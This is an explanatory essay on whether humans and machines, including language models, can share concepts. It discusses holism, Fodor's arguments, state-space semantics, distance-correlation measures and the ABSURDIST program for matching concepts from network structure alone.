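# Can humans and machines share concepts?

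## What does it mean for two minds to share a concept?

A concept is a reusable component of thought. It stands for a thing, a kind or a property, and it combines with other concepts to make thoughts. Anyone who thinks that birds fly, for example, is using a concept of birds and a concept of flying. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked what it takes for two people to have the same concept. Now that computers converse in ordinary language, the same question arises about a human and a machine.

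The psychologists Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) give a simple example in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*. Joan believes, correctly, that mushrooms grow from spores, while John believes that they grow from seeds. Much else that they know will differ too, because they have lived different lives. Yet nobody would conclude that Joan and John are talking about two different things. Even saying that John's concept of mushrooms is less informed than Joan's presupposes that both concepts are about the same thing.

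### What the two could have in common

One thing Joan and John share is the referent, the thing, kind or property in the world that a concept is about, since both think about mushrooms. They do not share a conception, which is the body of beliefs, examples and images that a particular thinker connects with a concept. In the encyclopedia entry *Concepts*, Shea (2024) includes typical features, remembered examples, scraps of theory, what a thing is for, sensory images, and feelings such as the awe that may come with the thought of a cathedral. Conceptions change all the time, but if John reads a book about fungi, it would be odd to say that he has lost his concept of mushrooms and acquired another. Some theorists use the word "concept" for the conception itself, which causes confusion. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) sharply distinguishes the store of information about a category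 from the mental representation that gives a thinker access to it.

So a conception can vary while the referent stays put. The reverse can happen as well. Goldstone and Rogosky open their paper with an exchange from Eugène Ionesco's play *The Bald Soprano*, in which Mr and Mrs Martin discover that each has a pretty two-year-old daughter named Alice with one white eye and one red eye. Mr Martin wonders whether they are the same girl. The two descriptions agree at every point and still do not settle the matter. There may be two Alices, in which case the parents' thoughts have different referents although nothing in what they believe marks the difference. (Cases of this shape are the starting point for externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or language community.)

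Cognitive significance concerns whether it is obvious to the thinker that two thoughts are about the same thing. Shea's example is the ancient Babylonian astronomers, who had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star and did not realise that both were Venus. An astronomer who judged the morning star bright and the evening star dim would have contradicted himself about Venus without being able to notice. His conceptions also differed, since one star rose in the morning and the other came out at night. But cognitive significance can differ even when conceptions do not. Someone might have heard of Cicero and of Tully, and know of each only that he was a Roman orator. The names belong to one man, and she has the same information about "both" apart from the names, but she could wonder whether Cicero ever met Tully.

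This matters between people as well as within one person's mind. The philosopher Brian Loar described two people watching a man on television, neither of whom realises that he is the man they both see on the train every morning. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the screen, and the other takes him to mean the man on the train. Both are thinking of the same man, but the hearer has still misunderstood. So sharing a referent is not enough for understanding. On one view that Shea reports, successful communication also requires sharing the conceptions of the referent that matter in the context.

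### Identity, similarity, correspondence

The strictest standard for sharing a concept is identity, which requires Joan and John to have one and the same concept. Schroeter and Schroeter give the case for this standard in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*. Having the same concept explains why it isn't just luck that people stay on one topic, however much their understanding of it varies. It also supports the logic of disagreement, since John contradicts Joan about how mushrooms grow only if "mushroom" contributes the same thing to both their claims. The drawbacks of the standard depend on what makes two concepts identical. If the whole conception has to match, the standard is unworkable, because John no longer shares the concept even with his earlier self once he has read the book on fungi. If only the referent has to match, the astronomers had just one concept of Venus, and it becomes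 hard to describe what they didn't know.

Instead of requiring identical concepts, one could require only similar ones, by counting the features or beliefs that two people both attach to a word and calling the concept shared when the count is high enough. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who argued hardest that shared concepts must be identical, objected that counting shared beliefs already presupposes that some beliefs are identical. A simpler problem is that John's concept of alligators is very similar to Joan's concept of crocodiles, but nobody wants to say that they share that concept.

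Goldstone and Rogosky's own proposal is that two people's concepts correspond when they play equivalent roles in their conceptual networks. A person's conceptual network is all of their concepts, with the relations of similarity, association and inference among them, and a concept's role is its place in that network. John's alligator concept does not correspond to Joan's crocodile concept, because John also has a crocodile concept that fits Joan's better. Whether two concepts correspond thus depends on the rest of both networks. Correspondence is a looser standard than identity, since Joan's and John's mushroom concepts can correspond despite the seeds. Goldstone and Rogosky think it is still strong enough to explain how people hold a conversation and how one person's concept survives a change of mind. They acknowledge, however, that we can know two concepts correspond without knowing what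 in the world either is about. For example, the Martins' networks might match perfectly even though their concepts are about two different girls.

None of these standards requires Joan's brain and John's to use the same physical code. Similarity and correspondence compare relations, and relations can match across very different materials. A paper map and a table of coordinates, for example, can both show which of two towns is nearer to a third. Even identity, which may seem stricter, can allow physical differences, since a word is the same word in print, in speech and in Braille, and a theorist can treat concepts the same way. Shea does so even within a single thinker. In a review that shares the title of Shea's book, *Concepts at the Interface*, Machery (2026) explains that Shea regards concepts as temporary labels in working memory. Two physically different labels are the same concept if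 they connect to the same lasting store of information. Machery finds this hard to reconcile with Shea's further claim that reasoning works on the form of thoughts alone, which seems to require labels of constant form. That difficulty is real, but it concerns how one thinker's labels relate to each other, so it gives no reason to require Joan's labels to look like John's.

The point also applies to any representational system, meaning anything that stores and uses internal states that stand for things. Brains and trained neural networks are both such systems, so the difference in what they are made of does not rule out a shared concept.

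### How much people differ

Joan and John seem to differ in one mistaken belief and share the rest. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how large such differences are and whether people notice them. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online labour market and asked half of them about ten common animals and the other half about ten American politicians. Each person was given one target and 36 pairs drawn from the other nine items, and chose which item in each pair was more similar to the target. For example, someone might be asked whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Every question appeared twice so that the researchers could separate stable judgements from careless clicking. Each time, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

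The researchers then grouped the participants by their patterns of answers, using a statistical model that does not fix the number of groups beforehand. Before using any answers, the model gives the next person a probability of *m*/(*n* + 1) of joining an existing group of *m* members, where *n* is the number of people already placed, and a probability of 1/(*n* + 1) of starting a new group. This favours a few large groups. Differences in answers favour more groups, because members of the same group should answer alike, apart from some noise. The researchers set the noise level from the participants' own consistency. People gave the same answer to repeated questions 88% of the time, so justifying a new group takes larger differences than this inconsistency would produce.

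With up to 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. To estimate how many variants exist beyond the sample, Marti and colleagues used a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. In its basic form, it adds roughly *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the observed number, where *f*₁ is the number of groups with one member and *f*₂ the number with two. Many single-member groups suggest that many variants remain unobserved. They estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes or no to questions such as whether a finch is smart, gave similar numbers. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

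Participants had little idea how many other people shared their answers. When actual agreement was anywhere from almost none to about 80%, they expected about two thirds of people to agree with them. Most believed they were in the majority even when hardly anybody else gave the same answer.

Marti and colleagues report that average agreement between people was 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%. But on a question with two possible answers, agreement averaged over all pairs in a large group cannot fall much below half, however the group splits, so 33% cannot be a plain share of matching answers. The count of variants does not depend on this figure, but it does depend on a short list of items and on questions repeated within a single sitting. Someone who judges whales by their habitat throughout one session may judge them by their ancestry next month, so the count may include temporary differences.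 It may also be too low, because, as the researchers point out, a longer list of questions would probably have turned up more variants.

They conclude that most people one meets will not share one's concept. In the terms set out above, they measured variation in conceptions. Someone who finds whales more like salmon and someone who finds them more like seals are both thinking about whales. Their whale concepts may well correspond, since neither network need contain a better match. Given these results, smooth conversation between Joan and John is poor evidence that their conceptions match, and one should be wary of drawing the same inference when one speaker is a machine.

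### How a machine represents words and images

A neural network is a series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Its weights, a very large number of adjustable values, determine what each layer does to the output of the one before. An embedding is the list of numbers (a vector) by which such a network represents a word, an image or a sentence. Early word vectors came from counts of which words occur together in a large body of text. As Goldstone and Rogosky explain, "cocoon" and "butterfly" end up with very similar vectors because they appear together or alongside similar words. A common measure of similarity between two vectors **u** and **v** is the cosine of the angle between them, **u**·**v**/(|**u**||**v**|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For images, the input is the colour values of the pixels. In a network trained to name the objects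 in photographs, two pictures of mushrooms will produce similar numbers in a late layer even if they have hardly a pixel in common. A single number in such a list usually means nothing on its own. Two networks trained separately will assign quite different lists to the same picture, so any likeness between the networks has to lie in how each network's lists relate to one another.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into words and pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting its weights so that the piece that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Shea suggests that the distributional hypothesis explains why this method works. According to this hypothesis, one can tell a word's meaning from the words that tend to occur near it. A model at this stage continues text but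 does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and then on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. In a variant, another AI system makes the comparisons. A text-only system is one whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text. Many current models also take in images.

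In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) put the animal and politician questions to ten openly available language models. They tried to make each one simulate a population, either by raising the randomness of its output or by telling it to answer as a person of a given age, home town and occupation. No model came close to the variety of conceptions found among humans, and models trained on human or AI preferences generally showed less variety than their counterparts without that training. The models were small and are now old. The study also tested whether one model can stand in for a crowd, which is a different question from whether it can share a concept with Joan. But the result suggests that a model will be closer to some people's conceptions than to others', as any one person is.

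### Two candidate ingredients

Goldstone and Rogosky distinguish two accounts of where a concept gets its meaning. On the "conceptual web" account, meaning comes from a concept's relations to other concepts. To share the concept of a mushroom, Joan and John would then need structural similarity, with the relations in her network mirroring those in his closely enough for their mushroom concepts to occupy the same place. On the "external grounding" account, meaning comes from a concept's connection to the world. They would then need causal contact, a chain of causes that links each of their concepts to mushrooms through the senses, instruments or other speakers.

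Joan and John agree about most things to do with mushrooms, and they have presumably seen some, eaten some and learned the word from people who had done the same. Because they have both a similar network of relations and causal contact with mushrooms, their case cannot show which of these makes their concept shared. A text-only language model relates "mushroom" to "spore", "forest", "soup", "poison" and many other words, but its only contact with mushrooms is through what people have written. Is a similar place in a similar network enough for it to share Joan's concept? If causal contact with mushrooms is also required, does contact that runs entirely through other people's sentences count?

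## If a concept depends on its whole network, can two different networks share it?

On the "conceptual web" account, which philosophers call conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from its role in the web. Goldstone and Rogosky cite the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who pointed out that "mutton" does not cover living sheep because we have the word "sheep", or cooked pig because we have the word "pork". He thought that without the word "mutton", its neighbours would take over its meaning. Goldstone and Rogosky also give the example of a strike in baseball, which nobody can understand without having heard of batters, balls and swings. Those ideas in turn depend on others from the same game.

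So a single meaning depends on many others, and people's networks differ. In their 1992 book *Holism*, Jerry Fodor and his fellow philosopher Ernest Lepore built an argument on this. One can set it out as follows, using "content" for what a concept contributes to the thoughts it appears in:

1. Two concepts have the same content only if they have the same conceptual role.
2. Any difference between two networks makes a difference to the role of every concept in them.
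3. No two people have exactly the same network.
4. Two people share a concept only if they have concepts with the same content.
5. So no two people share a concept.

Steps 1 and 2 together make up holism about content. The conclusion follows from the four premises, but almost nobody wants to accept it. Block (1998) explains in *Holism* that what John accepted before he read his book on fungi and what he rejected afterwards would have different meanings, which makes it hard to understand how anyone changes their mind. Agreement and translation become hard to understand for the same reason. The conclusion would also rule out a machine sharing a concept with Joan, but for a reason that isn't specific to machines.

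Whether the conclusion follows depends on how strictly one reads step 2. In a passage that Goldstone and Rogosky quote, Fodor and Lepore claim only that it "may well turn out" that two people have no thoughts in common. They define a holistic property as one that nothing has unless many other things have it too. Joan and John agree about thousands of things, so this fairly mild definition allows them to share all of those thoughts together. The conclusion is unavoidable only if every difference counts, however small or remote. Under the robust holism that Margolis and Laurence (1998) describe in *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, a small change in one place is likely to alter meanings throughout the system, so different people probably never mean the same thing.

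### Giving up holism

One response, called molecularism, is to deny step 2 and hold that only a few of a concept's relations belong to its meaning. Block's example is "chase", which might mean no more than "try to catch". Two people could then disagree about almost everything to do with chases and still share the concept. But it is hard to say which relations count. For example, growing from spores might be part of what "mushroom" means, or just something true of mushrooms.

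A principled answer seems to need the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried") from statements that are true because of how the world is. W. V. Quine attacked this distinction in 1951, and Fodor and Lepore believe it doesn't exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism*, however, philosophers have become more hopeful about it over the past few decades. Molecularism is therefore still viable, but it needs a way to tell whether Joan and John mean different things or only have different beliefs.

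Fodor denied step 1. As an atomist, he thought that a concept gets its content from a link to the world, not from any of its relations to other concepts. In his 1998 book *Concepts*, he says that two people share a concept when they have tokens of literally the same concept type, much as two printed copies of the word "mushroom" are tokens of one word. On this view, people who disagree about spores can still share the concept of a mushroom, because no belief about mushrooms is part of it.

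In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) give a reason to accept atomism. Many people who favour conceptual roles concede that at least some basic concepts, such as the concept of red, get their content from a causal connection with red things. Fodor and Lepore ask why, if that is enough for red, the concept of a dog shouldn't get its content from dogs in the same way, without help from neighbouring concepts. But atomism discards the different roles that would naturally have distinguished the Babylonian astronomers' two concepts of Venus, so it has to find another way to distinguish them.

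### Fodor's dilemma

Holists who want to keep roles usually reject step 4. They say that Joan's and John's concepts need only be similar in content. Fodor thought this only postpones the problem, and he used the example of George Washington to explain why.

Suppose two people agree about some things to do with Washington and disagree about others. A similarity theorist says that their concepts of Washington are similar to the extent that they share beliefs about him, perhaps with some beliefs counting for more than others. Fodor asks whether they literally share the beliefs on which they agree. Suppose both believe that Washington was a general. If they hold the same belief, they must have the same concept of a general, so the explanation of similarity relies on identical concepts, which the theory was meant to do without. If their beliefs are merely similar, the theorist still has to explain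 what makes beliefs similar, which was the original question. Comparing features instead of beliefs raises the same problem, because counting the features that two people's concepts of a bachelor have in common requires already knowing when a feature in one head is the same as a feature in the other.

This argument works against any measure of similarity that counts items common to both people. It doesn't obviously work against measures that need no common items, and the later replies to Fodor use measures of this kind.

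Fodor and Lepore also question what use a measure of similarity would be, even if we had one. A theory of meaning should specify when a sentence is true. If Nixon were in a coma on his deathbed, his condition would be very similar to death, but "Nixon is dead" would still be false. A theory of meaning should also help to explain what people do, and someone who wants a diamond won't settle for an imitation, even one made to look like a diamond. Fodor and Lepore think the underlying problem is that any two things are similar in some respect, and which respect it is can matter enormously. For example, a landscape looks mostly the same with or without a hungry tiger in it, but the difference is important.

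I take these cases to show less than they may seem to.

A similarity theorist can say that Joan's word "dead" applies to exactly the dead, and that she wants a diamond and nothing else, while holding that her concepts and John's are only similar. These claims each concern a single mind or language. Translation is harder for the theorist to explain because it relates one mind to another. A language has infinitely many sentences, so a translation scheme of finite length has to pair up the basic words and build the sentences from those pairs. Fodor and Lepore argue that this works if the paired words have the same meaning, but that if they are only similar, the similarity gets lost from one step to the next. "Cat" resembles part of "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. Part of that sentence resembles part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards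 and explosions are both dangerous. But nothing in the sentence about the explosion resembles a cat.

### Concepts as regions in a space

Fodor and Lepore were arguing against the philosopher Paul Churchland, who defended a theory called state-space semantics. In a neural network layer with three units, each unit's activity is a number, so any input produces three numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space. A layer with a hundred units gives a hundred-dimensional space. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2007) identifies concepts with the points, regions or trajectories in such activation spaces that matter to how the system works.

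One of his examples, reproduced in Calvo Garzón's (1999) *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, is a network that learns to tell the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. After training, the space of its middle layer divides into two regions, one for each kind of echo, and typical examples fall near a central point in their region. The network's rudimentary concept of a mine would be the region for mine echoes. Concepts that lie close together are similar in content, and a concept's role becomes its position relative to everything else in the space.

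Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that this only moves the old problem. Churchland could call two people's concepts similar if they occupied similar positions in the same space. But two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions, and knowing whether two dimensions stand for the same property requires knowing whether they have the same meaning. For example, one neural network may have three units in its middle layer and another ten, and the units in the first may have no counterparts in the second.

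### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that there is no need to match the dimensions. They give both networks the same *m* inputs and, in each network, measure the distance between the points that each pair of inputs produces. This makes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances per network, however many units it has. They then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. It will be 1 if the distances in one network are all the same multiple of those in the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Moving, turning or reflecting a whole space doesn't change its distances, and correlation ignores differences of scale.

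Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a series of light-intensity readings at different wavelengths. To imitate species with different sense organs, they presented the samples in four ways. The "real" encoding gave the network twelve readings as numbers between 0 and 1. The "binary" encoding wrote each reading as eight ones and zeros, and the "gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five units as a bump of activity. The "sequential" encoding replaced the readings with the sample's three-digit number in the list, which still helped somewhat because the list was in order of colour.

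The first experiment used five networks for each encoding, each with three units in its middle layer and different random starting weights. The second experiment used a longer version of the real encoding and a modified sequential one, and varied the middle layer from one unit to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task, so the results below are for three to ten.

| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
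|---|---|
| First experiment: same encoding, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| First experiment: real, binary and gaussian with one another | above 0.8 |
| First experiment: sequential with the other three | somewhat lower |
| Second experiment: same encoding, different numbers of units | 0.934 on average, for both encodings |
| Second experiment: real with sequential | about 0.3 |

There is good evidence that the number of units and the starting weights make little difference. In the second experiment, distances in the middle layer correlated only weakly with distances among the inputs (0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one), so the networks were not just copying their inputs.

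The evidence about different sense organs is weaker. Laakso and Cottrell also compared the encodings themselves, before any training. The distances in the real and gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, so those two "species" barely differed to start with. The binary encoding is a better test because its correlation with each of them was only about 0.6. Training brought those networks closer together. The sequential encoding is the strongest test because it had almost nothing in common with the others, and there the second experiment found a correlation of about 0.3 after training. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, which may be right. Still, these networks had learned the same five colour words and arranged the colours quite differently.

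Laakso and Cottrell accept that relations fix meaning, but they have shown that one can find out whether two spaces contain the same relations, or similar ones. Their method also avoids Fodor's dilemma, because it compares distances within each network and doesn't count shared beliefs or features. But this doesn't yet refute the argument from holism. By their criterion, two points represent the same thing if and only if they stand in the same distance relations, and a correlation of 0.93 shows only that the relations are similar. To conclude that the networks share concepts, they must also reject step 4 and accept similar content as enough. They also need to know beforehand which points in the two networks correspond, which was easy here because the same colour sample had produced both points in each pair.

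### Neurons and meanings

In 1998, Churchland called the result a "decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore. He imagined two networks that recognise the faces of four extended families, the Hatfields, McCoys, Wilsons and Andersons. In each network's space, one point marks each family's typical face, and the four points are the corners of a solid. If the two solids have the same shape, the networks have the same concepts, even if one solid sits at an angle inside a space with many more dimensions.

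In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore reply that they had asked how minds with different beliefs can have similar concepts, and Churchland instead explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. They compare this to asking how tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers. The dimensions of an activation space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties that a thinker takes things to have. Churchland therefore needs a further argument to show that similar brain states have similar content.

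They then try to show that the corresponding claim about meaning is false. Suppose that one person's concept of a rock has a position on just three dimensions, from hard to soft, from black to white and from heavy to light. A second person puts rocks in the same position on all three, but also has a dimension for how animate things are, and considers rocks much more animate than turtles. The smaller space fits inside the larger one, but Fodor and Lepore think the two people do not have similar concepts of a rock, and most readers will probably agree.

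This example counts against Churchland's idea of fitting one space inside another. I don't think it counts against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses all the dimensions of both spaces.

The second person's extra dimension changes the distances between rocks and other things, so the correlation falls, as it should. But we can't use the measure to determine how far the correlation can fall before two people no longer share the concept.

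The other objection, that similar brain states need not have similar content, is harder to answer. It fails if state-space semantics is true, because distances in activation space would then be relations of content, but that theory is the one in dispute. Laakso and Cottrell have some independent support. Their networks grouped colours much as people do, and NETtalk, an earlier network that learned to pronounce English text, grouped the hard "c" and "k" sounds together. This suggests that distances can reflect similarities that people recognise, at least in small networks trained to produce human labels.

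Measures of this kind have since become common. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a related method for comparing brain activity with computer models without first pairing neurons with model units. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers have obtained contradictory results with this method because they drew mistaken conclusions about mechanism from its scores. A high score is evidence that two systems arrange a set of inputs alike, but it takes further evidence to show that they do so for the same reasons.

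### Collateral information

Everyone knows facts about a thing that others who think about it don't, which philosophers call collateral information. In Fodor and Lepore's example, one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. They still seem to share the concept of Nebraska. But if the first person's network contains a relation that the second person's cannot contain, how much can two networks differ in this way before the theory implies that the concept is no longer shared? People can also give the same relation different weights. Two people may both judge philosophers and engineers partly by how well read they are, while one thinks that this matters for philosophers and the other that it matters for engineers.

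Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that a follower of Churchland cannot use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to meet this challenge. The design of the experiments supports him, because every network learned from the same colour samples and had to give the same five answers. The networks differed in their wiring and the form of their inputs, but none had learned anything about colours that the others had no chance to learn. A better test would give two networks only partly overlapping tasks, for instance by teaching one which colours belong to ripe fruit, and then check whether they still arrange the colours both have learned in a similar way.

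Nothing guarantees that it would. But the challenge succeeds only if every extra fact counts equally. Learning where Guadalajara is adds one distance to a concept that already has thousands and leaves most of the others unchanged. Experiments can settle whether such additions usually leave the rest of a network in place.

### Correspondence instead of identity

Goldstone and Rogosky accept that roles matter, that roles depend on the whole network, and that networks differ. Like similarity theorists, they reject step 4, but they replace it with a stricter requirement than similarity. Joan's and John's concepts must correspond, though they need not have the same content.

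The correspondences between two people's concepts depend on one another, but we can work them all out together, just as we can solve several equations with several unknowns when none can be solved by itself. Joan's mushroom concept corresponds to John's partly because both are close to a concept of spores or of forests, and whether their forest concepts correspond depends partly on their mushroom concepts. This circularity is harmless, though at first it looks like the second half of Fodor's dilemma. Goldstone and Rogosky wrote a computer program, ABSURDIST, that finds the correspondences from the similarities within each network alone, without assuming that any concept, belief or feature in one network is identical to one in the other.

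This method does assume that the relation it compares is the same in both networks. A distance of 7 in Joan's network is evidence about a distance of 7 in John's only if both measure similarity, and on comparable scales. Fodor could object that the method therefore still relies on identity. It does, but this identity is much less troublesome than identity of concepts, because a psychologist can find out how similar Joan takes two things to be from her ratings, or from how often she confuses them, without first settling whether she and John mean the same by "mushroom".

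Correspondence also meets Fodor and Lepore's requirements for a theory of meaning better than similarity does. Similarity comes in degrees, and one concept can resemble many others. In the program's results, a concept usually has one counterpart or none, and Goldstone and Rogosky think this explains why people say without hesitation that Joan and John have the same concept. Correspondence also provides the basic pairs of words for translation. One can translate "brown mushroom" by combining the counterparts of "brown" and "mushroom", and the result is a definite thought rather than a range of similar ones. Joan and John can still disagree, because his claim about seeds, translated into her concepts, conflicts with what she believes.

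Correspondence can't guarantee that the translation is true whenever the original is. If Joan counts truffles as mushrooms and John doesn't, their concepts may be each other's best match and still apply to different things. A matching role is therefore not enough for anyone who thinks that sharing a concept requires sharing a referent, and Fodor would have insisted on more than a matching role.

Calvo Garzón argued in his thesis that the kind of similarity a theorist like Churchland can use allows more than one translation between the same two networks. If several ways of pairing Joan's concepts with John's preserve the relations between concepts equally well, her mushroom concept has several equally good counterparts, and its role doesn't settle which of them she shares with him.

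## Can matching concepts be found from structure alone?

Calvo Garzón worried that two networks might allow several equally good translations. One can test this for any particular pair of networks by hiding every label and trying to recover the matching (the assignment of concepts in one system to their counterparts in the other) from the relations inside each system. If one assignment fits clearly better than all the others, a concept's role is enough to pick out its counterpart.

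### Four animals

Suppose one system has concepts of a dog, a wolf, a cat and a goldfish. Another system has concepts of the same four animals, but we know them only as *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*. In each system we can measure the distance between any two concepts, where a small distance means the system treats them as similar.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible matchings. To score one, we compare the distance between each pair of concepts in the first system with the distance between their counterparts in the second, square the difference, and add up the six results. The table shows this calculation for the two matchings with the lowest totals. In the better one, *r* is the dog, *p* the wolf, *s* the cat and *q* the goldfish. The other swaps the dog and the wolf.

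| First system | Best matching | Squared difference | Dog and wolf exchanged | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf: 2 | *r*–*p*: 2.3 | 0.09 | *p*–*r*: 2.3 | 0.09 |
| dog–cat: 4 | *r*–*s*: 4.1 | 0.01 | *p*–*s*: 4.8 | 0.64 |
| wolf–cat: 5 | *p*–*s*: 4.8 | 0.04 | *r*–*s*: 4.1 | 0.81 |
| dog–goldfish: 8 | *r*–*q*: 7.9 | 0.01 | *p*–*q*: 8.6 | 0.36 |
| wolf–goldfish: 9 | *p*–*q*: 8.6 | 0.16 | *r*–*q*: 7.9 | 1.21 |
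| cat–goldfish: 7 | *s*–*q*: 7.2 | 0.04 | *s*–*q*: 7.2 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 0.35 | | 3.15 |

Swapping the dog and the wolf makes the error nine times as large. The other 22 matchings are worse. Twenty of them pair the dog and the wolf with concepts at least 4.1 apart, so the dog–wolf distance alone adds at least 4.41 to the error. The other two swap the cat and the goldfish. Structure is enough to determine the matching here, even though none of the six distances is exactly the same in both systems.

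If the dog and the wolf in the first system were equally far from everything else, say 4.5 from the cat and 8.5 from the goldfish, both matchings in the table would have an error of 0.75. Measuring the second system more carefully wouldn't break the tie, because the distances in the first system would no longer distinguish the dog from the wolf. An anchor, which is a pair of concepts known from outside the two networks to match, would break the tie. If the owners of both systems look at the same dog and the second system responds with *r*, then *r* is the dog and *p* must be the wolf. An anchor for the cat wouldn't help, because the cat's match was already clear.

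As with the Martins' two Alices, a good match doesn't guarantee that two concepts refer to the same thing. The six distances could be the same even if *p* were a concept of foxes.

### Working out all the matches together

With fifteen concepts there are more than a trillion possible matchings, too many to score one at a time by hand and a nuisance even for a computer. ABSURDIST, the program by Goldstone and Rogosky, doesn't go through them. It has one unit for every possible pair of concepts, which makes sixteen units for the four animals. Each unit has an activation between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the program currently favours that pair. All units start close to 0.5, and on every cycle each receives a net input

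*N* = α*E* + β*R* − χ*I*

where *E* is any outside evidence that the two concepts match, *R* is excitation from similar relations, *I* is inhibition from rival pairs, and the three weights add up to 1. To test structure alone, Goldstone and Rogosky set α to 0, β to 0.4 and χ to 0.6. A positive net input pushes a unit towards 1 and a negative one pushes it towards 0.

For concept *i* in the first system and *k* in the second, the excitation is

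*R*(*i*,*k*) = Σ e^(−|*D*(*i*,*j*) − *D*′(*k*,*l*)|) · *C*(*j*,*l*) / (min(*m*,*n*) − 1)

The sum runs over every other concept *j* in the first system and every other concept *l* in the second. *D* and *D*′ are distances within the two systems, *C*(*j*,*l*) is the activation of the unit that pairs *j* with *l*, and *m* and *n* are the numbers of concepts. The unit for wolf and *p* can strongly support the unit for dog and *r*, because the distance from dog to wolf (2) is close to the distance from *r* to *p* (2.3). That support is weighted by the current activation of the unit for wolf and *p*. On the first cycle, when all sixteen units have an activation of 0.5, the unit for dog and *r* gets an excitation of 0.48, while the units that pair dog with *p*, *q* and *s* get between 0.33 and 0.35.

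Inhibition keeps the matching one-to-one. The unit that matches dog with *r* loses activation in proportion to the average activation of all the units that match either one with something else. After 4,000 cycles, the program accepts every pair whose unit has an activation above 0.55.

Because the units influence one another, ABSURDIST can separate concepts that look interchangeable. In one of Goldstone and Rogosky's examples, two concepts in a system of five have the same list of distances to the other four (187, 278, 333 and 400). The program still told them apart every time, because the concepts at those distances were different and had different relations to one another. So symmetry prevents matching only when one can reshuffle the concepts of a whole system without changing any distance, as with the altered dog and wolf.

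### More concepts, easier matching

The computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum claimed in 1991 that one could rename every concept in a huge knowledge base G001, G002 and so on, and still work out what each name meant. They expected this to get easier as the knowledge base grew. Goldstone and Rogosky tested the idea with simulations. They scattered points at random on a plane to make one system of concepts, then copied the points and shifted each copy slightly at random to make a second. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

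With 0.3% noise, ABSURDIST found every match in fewer than half the runs for systems of three concepts, in 74% of runs for five concepts and in 92% for fifteen. Fifteen concepts have 105 distances among them, compared with only three for three concepts, so each concept's position is much more distinctive. This outweighed the tighter crowding and the larger number of possible mismatches. When the program failed to find every match, it usually accepted no pairs at all.

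These systems are very easy to match, though, since one is a nearly perfect copy of the other. At 0.6% noise the program recovered all fifteen matches in only 17% of runs. Guessing would succeed less than once in a trillion tries, but this is still a steep fall for so little noise. For three concepts the rate was 23%, compared with about 17% for guessing. Some of this fragility may come from the program rather than the problem, because the coordinates ran from 0 to 1,000 and e^(−|*D* − *D*′|) is almost zero once two distances differ by about five. Still, the differences that Marti and colleagues found between people's judgements of animals are much larger than half a percent of noise. The simulations establish that relations can carry enough information to determine a matching, but they don't show whether the relations in real systems do.

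Real systems also lack some of each other's concepts. Suppose Joan and John both have concepts of mushrooms, fungi and spores, but only Joan has a concept of truffles and only John has one of morels. The one-to-one rule tends to match truffles with morels. In a small example of this kind, ABSURDIST matched the three shared concepts and left the other two unmatched, because their relations were too different for the unit joining them to stay active. It could also find a pattern of three concepts inside a system of seven. Goldstone and Rogosky offer these as illustrations and didn't measure how often the program succeeds when many concepts are missing.

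### What an anchor adds

Goldstone and Rogosky supplied an anchor by starting the unit for one correct match at 1 instead of 0.5. With fifteen concepts and 0.6% noise, the program got 31% of the individual matches right without an anchor. If the anchor had fixed only its own match, accuracy would have risen to (0.31 × 14 + 1)/15, or 35.6%. The actual gain was well above this kind of estimate for every size of system they tried, and the surplus generally grew with the size of the system. Once one match is established, the distances from that pair become reliable evidence for matching the other concepts.

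Outside evidence can also give a little information about each of many pairs. In a simulation with ten concepts, Goldstone and Rogosky let the program compare the absolute positions of points, as one might compare two people's concepts by the size and brightness of the things they picture. Relations alone gave better results than positions alone, and an equal mixture of the two was best, even though the total weight on evidence was the same in all three conditions. Position helps when a small shift makes one concept's distances look like its neighbour's, because the shift hardly changes the concept's position.

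In ABSURDIST, structural similarity and causal contact multiply each other's effect. A person and a machine whose conceptual networks are alike but too noisy to match by structure alone might need only a handful of shared labels to match nearly all their concepts. Philosophers have usually treated the two as competing, so that the more a concept's meaning owes to its connection with the world, the less it can owe to its role among other concepts.

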